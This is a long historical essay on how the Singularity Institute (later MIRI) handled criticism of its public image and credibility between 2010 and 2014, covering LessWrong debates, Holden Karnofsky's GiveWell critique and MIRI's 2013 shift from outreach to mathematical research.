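A commenter pointed out that Multifoliaterose wanted staff to say less but also demanded transparency. Multifoliaterose replied with his rule about evidence. The two demands conflict less than the commenter thought, because GiveWell mostly publishes its plans, its mistakes and the reasons for its decisions, which a charity can do without publicising every opinion its staff hold. They do conflict when a strange opinion is the reason for a plan.

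### The deleted post

The forum had recently been through an attempt to keep an idea from the public. In July 2010 Roko published an argument on LessWrong that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject because he thought the idea could harm people who read about it. More than one person reportedly had nightmares.

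The commenter who called this "an extreme PR disaster" was surprised that hardly anyone on the forum seemed aware of it. He counted Roko's departure as a second loss, since Roko was one of the few members whose writing could appeal to outsiders. A long-standing reader said the affair had made him think the institute was much less likely to succeed. Another member had lost more than 20 karma points over a post that came too close to the banned subject, and still did not know exactly what he had done wrong. Yudkowsky's only explanation to him was a terse reply linking to a horror story about a riddle that kills.

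On the other side, the commenter who expected few outsiders to hear of the deletion compared it to ordinary moderation at Hacker News, a technology forum where anonymous moderators remove stories without discussing why. He thought that any outsiders who did hear of it might discover LessWrong as a result. He still felt that Yudkowsky could have handled it better.

The ban soon came up in the discussion of unbelievable claims. When asked for examples, one participant posted partly blacked-out screenshots of the forbidden material. Others begged him to stop because they did not want to think about it. Another participant said that everyone likes to tell the tale of a forbidden topic, and that he was adding to the intrigue by leaking fragments.

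That observation proved accurate. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. Slate ran an article about it in 2014, and in 2018 newspapers reported that a joke about it had brought Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together. Those who had expected outsiders never to hear of the deletion were wrong. It is harder to tell whether the institute lost any support because of the story, since some people must have first heard of LessWrong through it.

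The affair does not prove that restraint fails, because Yudkowsky had removed something another person had already said in front of hundreds of readers, and they noticed. If he had never made the meteorite remark, there would have been nothing for anyone to notice.

### Another speaker, or other words

If Yudkowsky was the problem, other people could speak for the institute. One commenter, who doubted that the Singularity was an existential risk, thought the explanation "ought to come from anybody but Eliezer", who in the commenter's view wrote clearly on many subjects but not on that one. Another got the impression at the Summit that this was already happening, with Vassar acting as the institute's public face more than Yudkowsky. This commenter wanted the public to know the names of other staff, and thought a second research programme would help. Yudkowsky had written about half of the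 institute's publications, so outsiders had some reason to treat his opinions as the institute's.

Donors could also choose a different organisation. A member called orthonormal wrote that anyone who cared most about "an academically respectable account of existential risk" should fund Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and that the Singularity Institute was the better choice only for people who thought Friendly AI was by far the most important part of the problem. Such a narrow and radical aim made outright dismissal more likely, but orthonormal thought the strategy was correct for anyone who accepted that premise.

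The discussion then turned to what the Oxford institute would do with the money. One participant feared that its academic philosophers would spend any extra funds on writing more philosophy papers, even if the problem called for biology or programming. Another trusted it to reach people the Singularity Institute could not, those unable to follow the arguments themselves. If the Oxford researchers became convinced that Friendly AI deserved priority, they could pass money on or form a partnership. Supporting the Oxford institute was the most practical of the suggestions, because it already existed and nobody had to persuade Yudkowsky of anything.

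Another commenter proposed a new body, The Foundation to Reduce Existential Risk, whose staff would say only that they were trying to make sure the human race was still here in 1,000 years, and then offer a monthly donation plan. They would leave out the rest of the LessWrong worldview because the inferential distance was too great. Such a foundation would avoid much of the quarrel about honesty, since its staff would have nothing to hide about cryonics or the running of LessWrong if it took no position on either. But it would still have to decide which risks to spend the money on, and if it chose AI, it would need the same argument that people found hard to believe. The commenter ended by asking who had the resources for such a campaign, and no one in the thread answered.

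Changing the vocabulary would have been a much smaller step. One reader had never met the term "existential risk" before learning about the Singularity, although plenty of people worry about the end of the world. The same reader suggested replacing "Friendly AI" with "Ethical Artificial Intelligence". A second person adopted the new term at once. He had to go back two steps and explain whenever he mentioned Friendly AI to a newcomer, and he expected the new term to appeal to people who already bought ethical food. A third agreed that "Friendly" sounded unserious, but warned against seeking popularity for its own sake. As an example, the institute could gain a vast following by calling its subject "end time", because many people expected the world to end in December 2012, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ran out.

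The right word also depended on the listener. When someone described a superintelligence as a god, another member objected that religious language would stop people thinking and make the Singularity look like a faith. But a committed atheist said the comparison made him want to give the institute everything he had.

New terms such as "Ethical AI" can be used with complete honesty, but they could not have resolved multifoliaterose's complaint, because the mathematics students he described had rejected what Yudkowsky said about himself.

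### Better arguments

SarahC objected that the institute lacked justification for its claims, and answering her would take research more than tact. She wanted to know how anyone could predict technologies that did not exist yet, and whether the method had worked before. She also thought an organisation worried about AI should be in close touch with computer science departments.

Another sceptic asked for the calculation that should lead a person to donate. Someone offered a rough one, assuming that AI had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction within 100 years and that spending $10 million a year would cut that risk by a tenth. They concluded that a billion dollars over the century would save an expected million lives at $1,000 each, about as good as the most efficient conventional charities. The assumptions actually give 7 million lives (a tenth of 1 per cent of some 7 billion people),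 or about $140 a life. The sceptic replied that he could not see where the 1 per cent came from and was unwilling to make up such a number.

Other commenters doubted that anyone could do better. Astronomers can calculate the danger from asteroids because orbits are predictable and past impacts are visible on the Moon. Nothing comparable exists for a machine of human intelligence that can read its own source code, and the person who had supplied the estimate thought such evidence would be unavailable "right up until it's too late". If so, multifoliaterose's rule about abundant evidence would have kept the institute from speaking for as long as its warnings could be useful. A rule requiring published arguments, open to expert criticism, would have been easier to defend. The institute had already raised money for several academic papers and an introduction to the Singularity for newcomers, and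 one commenter proposed judging it by whether they appeared.

The subject came up again a few months later in *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, which was on LessWrong by March 2011. It describes how an influential enemy could portray the community as a cult by pointing to a heaven and a hell in the form of good and bad Singularities, appeals that frightened people into donating, and a voting system that rewarded conformity. The suggested defences, hardly any of which involved saying less, included an introductory guide, less jargon, accessible accounts, paid reviews by independent experts and a separate website for matters concerning the institute.

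In the most detailed reply, a contributor who had read nearly all the literature on machine ethics wrote that the institute was almost a decade ahead of it, partly because its staff had not spent their time on journal articles. But as a result, a visitor looking for the institute's accomplishments would find no article in a peer-reviewed journal, and people kept asking why nobody could just tell a machine to maximise human happiness. The contributor was writing a fully cited answer to that question and wanted a similar short guide for every major idea. The contributor thought this work was worth the effort, "though probably not for somebody like Yudkowsky", whose time was better spent on theory.

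Another reply compared LessWrong to a book group, which does not have to persuade newcomers that the book is worth reading. This is a fair defence of a forum but not of an organisation asking for money, and the two were hard to separate while the institute's own website described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Another proposal was to advertise the forum with slogans about winning, which a critic thought would attract admirers of self-help books and drive away everyone else. Several people assumed that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel was already promoting the forum effectively. One of them asked how many of its readers had looked at LessWrong and never come back, but no one had counted.

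### The author's second thoughts

By then multifoliaterose had listed eight of his own errors in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. He had begun the series during the Summit, criticised without praising, assumed that people who disagreed with him were arguing in bad faith, and kept posting while upset. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), the third post of the series, he had criticised Yudkowsky personally before trying gentler ways to make his point.

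Two of his other errors resemble those he had found in Yudkowsky. He said he had very little confidence in Yudkowsky's project before explaining why, which sounded absurd to many readers. He also recommended charities working in poor countries to an audience concerned with the distant future, without giving his reasons or discussing orthonormal's suggestion of the Oxford institute. Readers decided that he was hostile to the whole cause, and he believed that some of those he most wanted to influence had stopped taking him seriously. His experience fits the theory of spillover, but it is a single case that he interpreted himself.

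After long conversations with Shulman, he also concluded that he had misread some of the institute's policies and that it was doing valuable things he had not known about. He remained pessimistic only about the plan for Yudkowsky and a dozen or fewer colleagues to build a Friendly AI by themselves. He wrote that Yudkowsky's networking and advocacy "may be positive and highly significant".

He went further in his notes of February 2014. In the note on *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, he wrote that the post carried negative connotations he had tried to avoid, and that he would now frame it differently. In that note and those on *Other Existential Risks* and the original post, he wrote that the institute had "evolved substantially" since 2010 and that his criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it was in 2014.

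## The critiques of 2012: credibility from results or from presentation

In 2010 multifoliaterose had mainly wanted the Singularity Institute's staff to claim less, but the critics of 2012 mostly wanted them to produce more mathematics, journal articles and other work that outsiders could check. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, invited some of this criticism. The rest came from Holden Karnofsky, who explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

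### The "arrogance problem"

Muehlhauser started at the institute as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. Soon afterwards he wrote a post about how rationality had improved his life, and some readers took it as a boast. He thought this was part of a larger pattern. In *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he asked LessWrong readers where the institute was too arrogant and what it should do about it.

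He quoted a friend who said that among academic mathematicians and undergraduates at Caltech, it is taboo to "toot your own horn". People there gain status from achievements that others notice, and must appear not to care about status. The friend thought that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky did not grasp this because neither had formal technical training, and that a mathematician who heard Yudkowsky claim world-class ability, then found no technical publications, would conclude that Yudkowsky did not know the field. This was partly why the friend had not donated until meeting someone from the institute in person.

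The friend's account is better evidence than most of the 2010 thread because it describes the friend's own decision, not a guess about other people's. But it concerns one donor, who did eventually give. Several readers could not remember Yudkowsky ever claiming world-class mathematical ability, and he challenged anyone to find a place where he had called himself a mathematical genius. One reader cited an essay in which Yudkowsky compared himself with the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The reader admitted that Yudkowsky never made the claim outright, but thought he had placed himself on the fringes of genius.

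Yudkowsky suspected that people had invented much of the supposed arrogance because they were instinctively alarmed by anyone "trying to accomplish goals beyond your social status". Someone replied that acting above one's station is a fair working definition of arrogance. If Yudkowsky was right, softer wording would have helped little, because people were reacting to the goal itself. Another participant compared credentials to a "little dance" that people with money expect, wasteful but easier to perform than to abolish. The commenter NihilCredo disagreed that it was wasteful. He argued that every funder faces a thousand hopeful projects and can't analyse them all, so it is efficient to ask each for some standard sign of competence.

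XiXiDu, who had collected scornful remarks about Yudkowsky in 2010, now collected statements Yudkowsky himself had made, including a description of ordinary researchers at an AI conference as "way below the level of the big names". Muehlhauser thought the statements sounded arrogant, but asked whether any of them were false. One reader answered that a true statement can still have an unpleasant tone. Another thought the statements implied that Yudkowsky understood AI better than nearly everyone in a field that included Google and IBM. This reader thought this improbable and wanted to see achievements greater than theirs before believing it.

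A different commenter judged whether people were crackpots by the ratio of their boasts to their accomplishments. The institute could improve this ratio by boasting less or accomplishing more, and most of the advice favoured accomplishing more. One contributor's first suggestion, "by a big margin", was to produce new formal results in mathematics. The second was to communicate more carefully, with Karnofsky and Carl Shulman as models. A commenter called Shmi, who had been to graduate school in physics, wanted Yudkowsky to post at least a couple of properly referenced papers a year and submit them to conferences or peer-reviewed journals. XiXiDu pointed out that even the science fiction novelist Greg Egan had co-written a paper on quantum gravity. Egan's co-author, the mathematical physicist John Baez, called him "incredibly smart", and XiXiDu thought academics should be saying the same of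 Yudkowsky if it was true.

Multifoliaterose also joined the discussion. He said that his 2010 post had come out of the academic culture the others were describing, that he now realised its norm of modesty was unusually strong, and that to that extent his criticism had been "off-base". His concession weakens the case for generalising from his fellow mathematics students to other listeners. It matters less for recruitment, because people trained in mathematics were among those the institute most wanted to attract.

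### Journals or blog posts

Muehlhauser agreed that technical papers by Yudkowsky would improve the institute's credibility, but doubted that writing them was the best use of Yudkowsky's time. In March 2011 he had urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals. A month later, after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area and hearing the staff's reasons, he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

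He gave a fuller version that December in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2011). More people read Yudkowsky's blog posts, or the drafts on Bostrom's website, than read the journals. Much of the work on an article often comes after acceptance, when the author spends dozens of hours adjusting sentences. Reviewers tend to dislike weird-sounding ideas, and publication takes four months to two years. Academics put up with this because they need tenure, but the institute wanted to solve its problems quickly. Muehlhauser still welcomed some journal articles, since prestige draws attention to neglected subjects. He estimated that the institute had the ideas for 30 to 40 papers and lacked only people to write them up.

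There was some evidence that self-published work could reach academics. A commenter under the April post had just read a doctoral dissertation from Rutgers University, which has one of the top-ranked philosophy departments. Its introduction named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as its three inspirations, and discussed Yudkowsky's at the greatest length. The commenter still favoured publishing in mainstream venues.

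Muehlhauser's example was the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Tim Gowers invited readers of his blog to help solve a difficult problem. In 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had solved a harder problem than the one he had set. Muehlhauser said that LessWrong had made progress on decision theory in much the same way. The example shows how fast open collaboration can be, but it is weaker as an argument about credibility, because other mathematicians had good reason to read the blog before it produced anything. Gowers had already won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and so had Terence Tao, who joined within hours.

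Several people argued that peer review does more than confer credibility. Under the April post, one wrote that reviewers' criticisms usually improve a paper, and that they stop authors from misdescribing opponents or citing the literature selectively, which readers from outside the speciality could not detect. In the arrogance thread, a commenter called Bugmaster explained why Muehlhauser's answer grated. Bugmaster said that many people regard publication as a test, because the best scholars in a field will then look for flaws in the idea, so saying that Yudkowsky's time is too valuable for this can sound like a claim that everyone already knows he is right. Muehlhauser replied that he had not meant that, only that there were many ways to reduce existential risk.

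The number of readers is also a poor measure of how much a paper helps its author's reputation. When Muehlhauser listed the Harry Potter novel among Yudkowsky's achievements, a critic answered that it impresses only people who have read it, whereas a journal article raises its author's status even among people who haven't. Somebody else objected that most of the public has heard of Harry Potter but not of academic journals. Both were right, but about different audiences: a blog post or a novel could bring in curious readers, and Muehlhauser credited the novel with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the institute's summer 2011 appeal, but a professor deciding whether to spend an afternoon on Friendly AI needed some other reason to trust the author.

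The extra work would have taken less time than Muehlhauser implied. If each article took 100 extra hours (an invented figure), the two papers a year that Shmi wanted would have used a tenth of a 2,000-hour working year. Shmi added that a "starving grad student" would do the editing and formatting for Yudkowsky for very little money, and another reader offered to do it for free. By May, Muehlhauser himself had a dozen papers in development and was leaving most of the work to remote collaborators, putting in only 5 to 20 per cent of the hours.

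Commenters disagreed about whether papers would change anyone's behaviour. One, thomblake, doubted that even the people asking for them would act differently if they appeared. A long-standing donor answered that the shortage of publications was one of the main reasons he had wondered whether to keep giving. Another commenter, antigonus, thought "publish more papers" was shorthand for defending the institute's ideas well enough that many experts outside its own movement would take them seriously, which a long list of articles read only by supporters would not achieve.

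### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky had already asked for this kind of evidence in the interview of February 2011, when he told the institute's staff that he accepted many of their controversial premises but was far from convinced that they had the right team. He argued that people with rare insight should be able to turn it into something impressive, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The institute had few of these, and he thought its philosophy publications were of doubtful relevance. Staff said they were already pushing to publish in academic journals to prove themselves. They were more wary of patents and products, because spreading knowledge that helped others build AI could be dangerous. Karnofsky suggested speech recognition and translation as harmless areas, but staff disagreed.

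This exchange exposed a difficulty with earning credibility through results. An organisation that considers some of its best work too dangerous to publish can't use that work to win trust. It also can't test its main prediction in advance. It can only show ability on related problems and hope outsiders draw the right conclusion.

In May 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained GiveWell's decision not to recommend the institute, using arguments that were his own. He thought the institute's approach to AI would most likely have no effect on the risk, but was more likely to increase it than to reduce it. He also judged the institute by how well it had argued its case. He had read a very large proportion of its public writing and found no clear answer to any of his three main objections. One objection was that the institute neglected the possibility of AI that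 only gives advice, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, and does not act by itself. Since raising awareness of AI risk was one of the institute's major goals, he took the lack of clear and concise arguments as a sign of poor general competence.

He also expected claims with such enormous implications to attract more impressive endorsements if the institute argued them well. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. He had the impression from their talks at the Singularity Summit that they disagreed with those views. He thought they might be supporting the institute because of the Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology.

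The lack of endorsements is ambiguous evidence, however. If multifoliaterose was right in 2010 that people avoid a cause for fear of looking ridiculous, experts might have kept quiet about the institute even if its arguments were good. Muehlhauser gave a simpler explanation in a longer reply that July, saying that as far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements.

Karnofsky's most personal criticism was that staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. He had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with little in them, but he thought they no more proved Yudkowsky's rationality than enjoyable essays on basketball would prove that the writer could play. In his view, better evidence would be successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or accumulated wealth and power. He quoted Yudkowsky's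 warning not to define a rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

Karnofsky thought this belief made the institute worse at communicating. He believed that when the institute failed to persuade people, it often decided that they reasoned badly instead of re-examining its own arguments. Multifoliaterose had attributed much the same attitude to Michael Vassar in 2010. Karnofsky also thought the belief led the institute to look for staff and advice mainly among people who already shared its views.

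Wealth and power are crude measures of rationality, since luck and inherited advantages contribute to both. But Karnofsky was open to other evidence, and his main point does not depend on those measures. People who offer to train others in rationality should be able to show that it has worked for them.

### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser had read a draft of the post, and Karnofsky printed his response at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour.

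In the comments, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. Before then, anyone who wanted the basics of AI risk in plain language had to read the Sequences, which run to more than a million words, or an academic chapter by Yudkowsky. There was now a short introduction, *Facing the Singularity*, in several languages, as well as monthly progress reports and a list of open research problems that had taken him 16 hours to write. He presented these changes only as evidence that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

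Muehlhauser was blunter when someone suggested that the improvements had depended on more money. He said many of them came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became director and telephoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things," he wrote, adding that the institute had lacked general rationality. Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of funds, and that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. In his July reply, Muehlhauser objected that psychologists do not measure rationality by worldly success, but he granted that staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality.

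Karnofsky's advice to donors resembled multifoliaterose's. He thought that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it, partly because of the incentive it created. Donors who cared about existential risk could put the money into a fund and say they meant to grant it later to organisations working to reduce such risks. Multifoliaterose had set a vague condition about how staff should speak. Karnofsky instead promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies, provided that the institute's director or a majority of its board formally endorsed them. The institute would then have to decide which arguments it stood behind, and critics would no longer have to guess from Yudkowsky's posts.

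Karnofsky's case also bears on whether people who disbelieve the institute come to doubt its cause. He rejected the institute's central argument and doubted its competence, yet he called existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and planned to investigate it further. Like JRMayne in 2010, he kept his opinion of the organisation separate from his opinion of the subject. But he had spent years reading and talking to the institute's supporters, and a person who has heard only one odd remark may not make the same distinction.

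### More papers, and what kind

The institute had begun to change its priorities before either critique. As an intern, Muehlhauser had spent more than a hundred hours working with everyone there on its first strategic plan. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), published that August, put "public-facing research" first among its priorities for 2011 and 2012. Staff expected this research to advance the institute's mission directly and to improve its credibility, which would help it raise money and work with the most talented researchers. Outreach, education and fundraising came second, ahead of better management and the Summit.

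The order of priorities did not determine how people spent their time. If income stayed level, Yudkowsky was to finish his popular books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI, and the institute would hire two more full-time researchers only if fundraising grew by $500,000. Karnofsky welcomed the plan as a step towards transparency but found no clear measures of success in it, only basic tasks such as a new website and vague goals such as publishing more papers. He complained that Yudkowsky's books and the staff's LessWrong posts neither advanced the theory nor engaged the people most likely to build AI. Muehlhauser replied in July that the institute had needed to build a movement first, because until very recently it had too little money and too few interested people to form a research team.

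In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser announced that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined, even though some papers scheduled for 2012 had slipped into 2013, the kind of delay he had complained about. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because he had described the total before September 2011 as "very few". Still, it shows that the institute could publish more without giving up its other work. The same newsletter called 2012 the institute's most successful fundraising year yet, but so much else had changed that nobody could tell how much the papers had contributed.

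The critics had asked for different things, so more papers did not necessarily satisfy them. Karnofsky wanted achievements outside philosophy and clear answers to his objections, while Shmi and others wanted mathematics. Muehlhauser had said in the arrogance thread that most of the 30 to 40 papers waiting to be written concerned strategy, not decision theory. The institute had also hired a philosopher, Rachael Briggs, to explain its main technical result for a leading philosophy journal. Papers on strategy could make the case for AI risk easier to examine, but mathematicians had little evidence by which to judge the institute's technical ability until it made mathematical research its priority in 2013.

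## The 2013 decision to cut public outreach

The institute's turn to mathematics began in mid-2012, when Singularity University, which some academics confused with it, offered to buy the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute provisionally decided to do less outreach if the sale went through. It would have kept running the Summit without a buyer, according to MIRI's later review of its outreach, so the decision was partly due to chance.

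On 6 December, Singularity University (2012) announced its purchase of the Singularity Summit. The deal included the Singularity Institute's name and web address, so the institute had to rename itself, and it also gave up its largest live audience. A notice for a talk that month at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, put the Summit's attendance at about 1,000 and listed Time, Wired and The New York Times among the publications that had covered it.

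Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had spent 12 years mainly building a movement, and announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He meant that the community now contained enough qualified researchers to hire, if the institute could afford them. The institute's rationality training moved to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), along with some of the donors who had funded it.

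The new name, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) reported that researchers in its market research said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". People on LessWrong had been asking for less off-putting vocabulary since 2010, and the new name gave them some of it, though the change came about because of a clause in a sale.

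### The reasons for doing less

MIRI's staff spent dozens of hours on planning between January and March and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. In the strategy it published that spring, MIRI gave two reasons for putting much less effort into public outreach. First, it doubted that the next year's outreach would achieve as much as earlier efforts, which it did not call a mistake and which had brought its mission to thousands of people.

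The second reason was that others were better placed to do outreach. Bostrom's institute at Oxford was doing more of it, and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had just received a lot of press coverage, was starting to. MIRI said it could not match the prestige of either university. People had proposed a different speaker as one of the remedies in 2010. MIRI adopted that remedy without conceding multifoliaterose's point, since it wrote only about what Oxford and Cambridge could add, not about any harm its own staff had done.

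It chose mathematics for its research partly because academics would listen. Research on strategy, meaning how AI might develop and what to do about it, crosses several disciplines and depends on assumptions many academics do not share. A mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a precisely stated problem, and may enjoy working on it without believing it matters to humanity.

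MIRI's example came from a week-long workshop of four people in November 2012. They had looked for a way round Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that, roughly, a formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Their system describes the probability of sentences instead of their truth, but not with perfect precision. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft, several professional mathematicians had commented on it, including Timothy Gowers, whose open collaboration Muehlhauser had held up as a model in 2011.

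This was the kind of attention the critics of 2012 had said the institute lacked. But MIRI got it by leaving out the steps that strangers found hard to accept, so the attention is evidence that mathematicians found the result interesting, but not that they had begun to worry about AI. Muehlhauser came to see this as a limitation. In MIRI's review of its 2013 research, he wrote that people who treated the problems as pure mathematics could work all day on something close to Friendly AI and produce nothing of use to it. The people who contributed most were thinking explicitly about Friendly AI, so somebody still had to persuade them that it mattered.

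MIRI did find new people through its workshops. It held five in 2013, with 35 researchers. Between June and December it received 227 serious applications for future workshops and judged 60 applicants promising. Of these, 23 attended a workshop that year, and about half of the 23 had had little or no previous contact with MIRI. Nearly all the 35 participants were under 30, and only three held faculty posts at the rank of assistant professor or above. Muehlhauser was disappointed by how little independent work on Friendly AI resulted.

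### Which academics to approach

Karnofsky had helped provoke the change of direction, but he was not satisfied with it. On 27 October 2013 he met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science graduate student, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI published a summary of their disagreements the following January (MIRI 2014).

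In the edited transcript released by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky argued that Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. He said it needed to become an academic field like string theory, so MIRI should spend more time persuading researchers who worked on AI and less on whichever academics happened to pay attention. Steinhardt also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Muehlhauser was puzzled, because he thought engaging academics was already a large part of his daily work. He added that technical problems attracted exceptionally clever people more easily than strategy did, and that he hoped to get them thinking about strategy afterwards. He was already inviting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

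Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind a safety issue, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard and got harder as the danger got stranger. He ranked asteroids as the easiest to understand, followed by global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and Friendly AI, and he expected governments to stop understanding somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology. He cited the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and which he said had tried to engage academics without success. Amodei replied that NASA took asteroids seriously, and that he believed DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. None of these examples involved AI, and the meeting did not settle the question.

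The conversation also showed that choosing problems for their appeal to outsiders could mislead people about MIRI's priorities. MIRI had been publicising the Löbian obstacle, a logical difficulty that arises when a program tries to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky explained that he valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and that it might never come up in building a real AI. Steinhardt had heard him say so several times and had still assumed that MIRI expected to have to overcome it. Yudkowsky admitted to "some very great difficulty" in getting this across. Readers who saw only the papers were likely to mistake a good introductory exercise for a priority too, since even a computer scientist who knew MIRI's staff had done so.

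### Direct and indirect outreach in 2013

In January 2014, Muehlhauser reviewed the outreach done in 2013. He called outreach direct if it presented the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and indirect if it presented ideas that might prepare people for that problem, such as effective altruism (the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good), applied rationality or global catastrophic risks. The figures below are MIRI's.

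| Activity in 2013 | What MIRI recorded | Muehlhauser's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | | |
| New website | 28,613 visitors a month, against 14,843 for the old site | Clearly worthwhile |
| Newsletter | 10,024 subscribers in December, against 9,152 in January | Grew only slightly |
| Two events in the San Francisco Bay Area | About 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of MIRI | Kept supporters in touch, but no major press |
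| Talks at six venues | About 195 people, estimated from memory | Known donations from one venue only |
| Two ebooks | 1,379 sales of one, at least 1,240 downloads of the other | Probably worth the expense |
| Networking about AI risk | No count | Negligible value |
| **Indirect** | | |
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel | Over 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters, bringing perhaps 100 to 400 readers a month to the online version | Commonest first contact among new contributors |
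| Carl Shulman's work for the Centre for Effective Altruism | No figures | Measurable effect on money and attention for long-term causes |
| Posts on LessWrong | No figures | Hard to measure |

Website traffic nearly doubled in a year when MIRI was trying to do less outreach. But Muehlhauser wanted donors and researchers, and could trace few of them to website visits or event attendance. He had invited several major journalists to both events, one of which launched *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book about the dangers of AI, but neither led to a major story. The talks at Stanford, Oxford and three technology companies produced no specific sign of benefit beyond keeping MIRI in touch with people it already knew. He had not expected results so soon, but still counted their absence as some evidence against such talks.

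When someone first donated or did useful research, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had got involved and traced the story back to their first contact with MIRI or its friends. The novel was the most common answer, followed by the Sequences. He concluded that in 2014 MIRI should cut direct outreach further, give Yudkowsky time to write more chapters, hand out more paperbacks and publish the Sequences as an ebook.

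### Distance or selection

Muehlhauser had two explanations for the difference. One was inferential distance. He and his colleagues tried several ways of presenting AI risk at networking events, but none engaged people who had not already encountered effective altruism, rationality or catastrophic risk. Talks led to donations at only one venue, the Effective Altruism Summit, where the audience needed fewer inferential steps to follow the argument.

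The other explanation was that each channel attracts different people. In the early years Yudkowsky had appealed directly for work on superintelligence, and the people who answered were interested in future technology but did not necessarily reason well. Muehlhauser compared their typical responses to basic arguments with "the output of a free association task". The Sequences and the novel appealed to people who wanted to improve their reasoning, and in MIRI's experience those people were more likely to do something useful when they later heard the case for AI risk.

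On MIRI's account, leading with strange claims had left it with too many poor reasoners. This is hard to reconcile with the view, which multifoliaterose attributed to Vassar in 2010, that such claims would put off only poor reasoners.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If distance is the obstacle, a patient speaker can take almost any intelligent audience through the missing steps. If the essays work mainly by selection, they change few minds and mostly help MIRI find people who were already receptive, so better explanations at a technology company would achieve little. The 2013 results fit both explanations, because people at the Effective Altruism Summit had already learned some of the ideas and had also chosen to attend.

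Steinhardt offered a third explanation for the trouble with researchers in a conversation with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014, summarised in MIRI (2014). He said that cultural and communication distance might matter more than inferential distance. He would have started with the harm that badly engineered systems do and society's growing reliance on autonomous ones, and then asked how to avoid unacceptable software errors. This argument requires a computer scientist to accept very little that is new. Muehlhauser had once drafted a piece along those lines, but said that some people were not excited about the framing. He agreed that style mattered. The top researchers he spoke to complained most often that MIRI's work was too informal, or so unclear that following it took more effort than they were willing to make.

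### How far the evidence goes

Muehlhauser called his review personal and qualitative, and its main finding rests on conversations with people who had already decided to help. He could learn from them where helpers came from, but not how many people each channel had reached without result or put off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people read the novel and one in 5,000 later helps MIRI, while one in 50 of the 195 people at the talks does. The novel then accounts for 20 helpers and the talks for about four. Most of these helpers first came to MIRI through the novel, although a person at a talk was 100 times as likely to help. MIRI might still have been right to prefer the novel if it produced more helpers per hour of work. But Muehlhauser did not estimate the hours Yudkowsky spent on it, and MIRI was paying Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote.

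The timing also favoured the novel. Yudkowsky had been publishing it since 2010, so its earliest readers had nearly four years to become donors or researchers, while some people at the talks had only a few months.

How someone first encountered the subject is also a poor guide to what persuaded them. The anonymous supporter in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) got to know the subject through Yudkowsky's writing, but decided to give after following arguments on LessWrong about AI itself. Karnofsky's 2012 critique was among the biggest influences. The donor thought its objections were plainly mistaken, found that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky rejected them for similar reasons, and so trusted the institute more. The decision took four months. Muehlhauser's method would credit only whatever this donor read first, not the direct arguments that came later.

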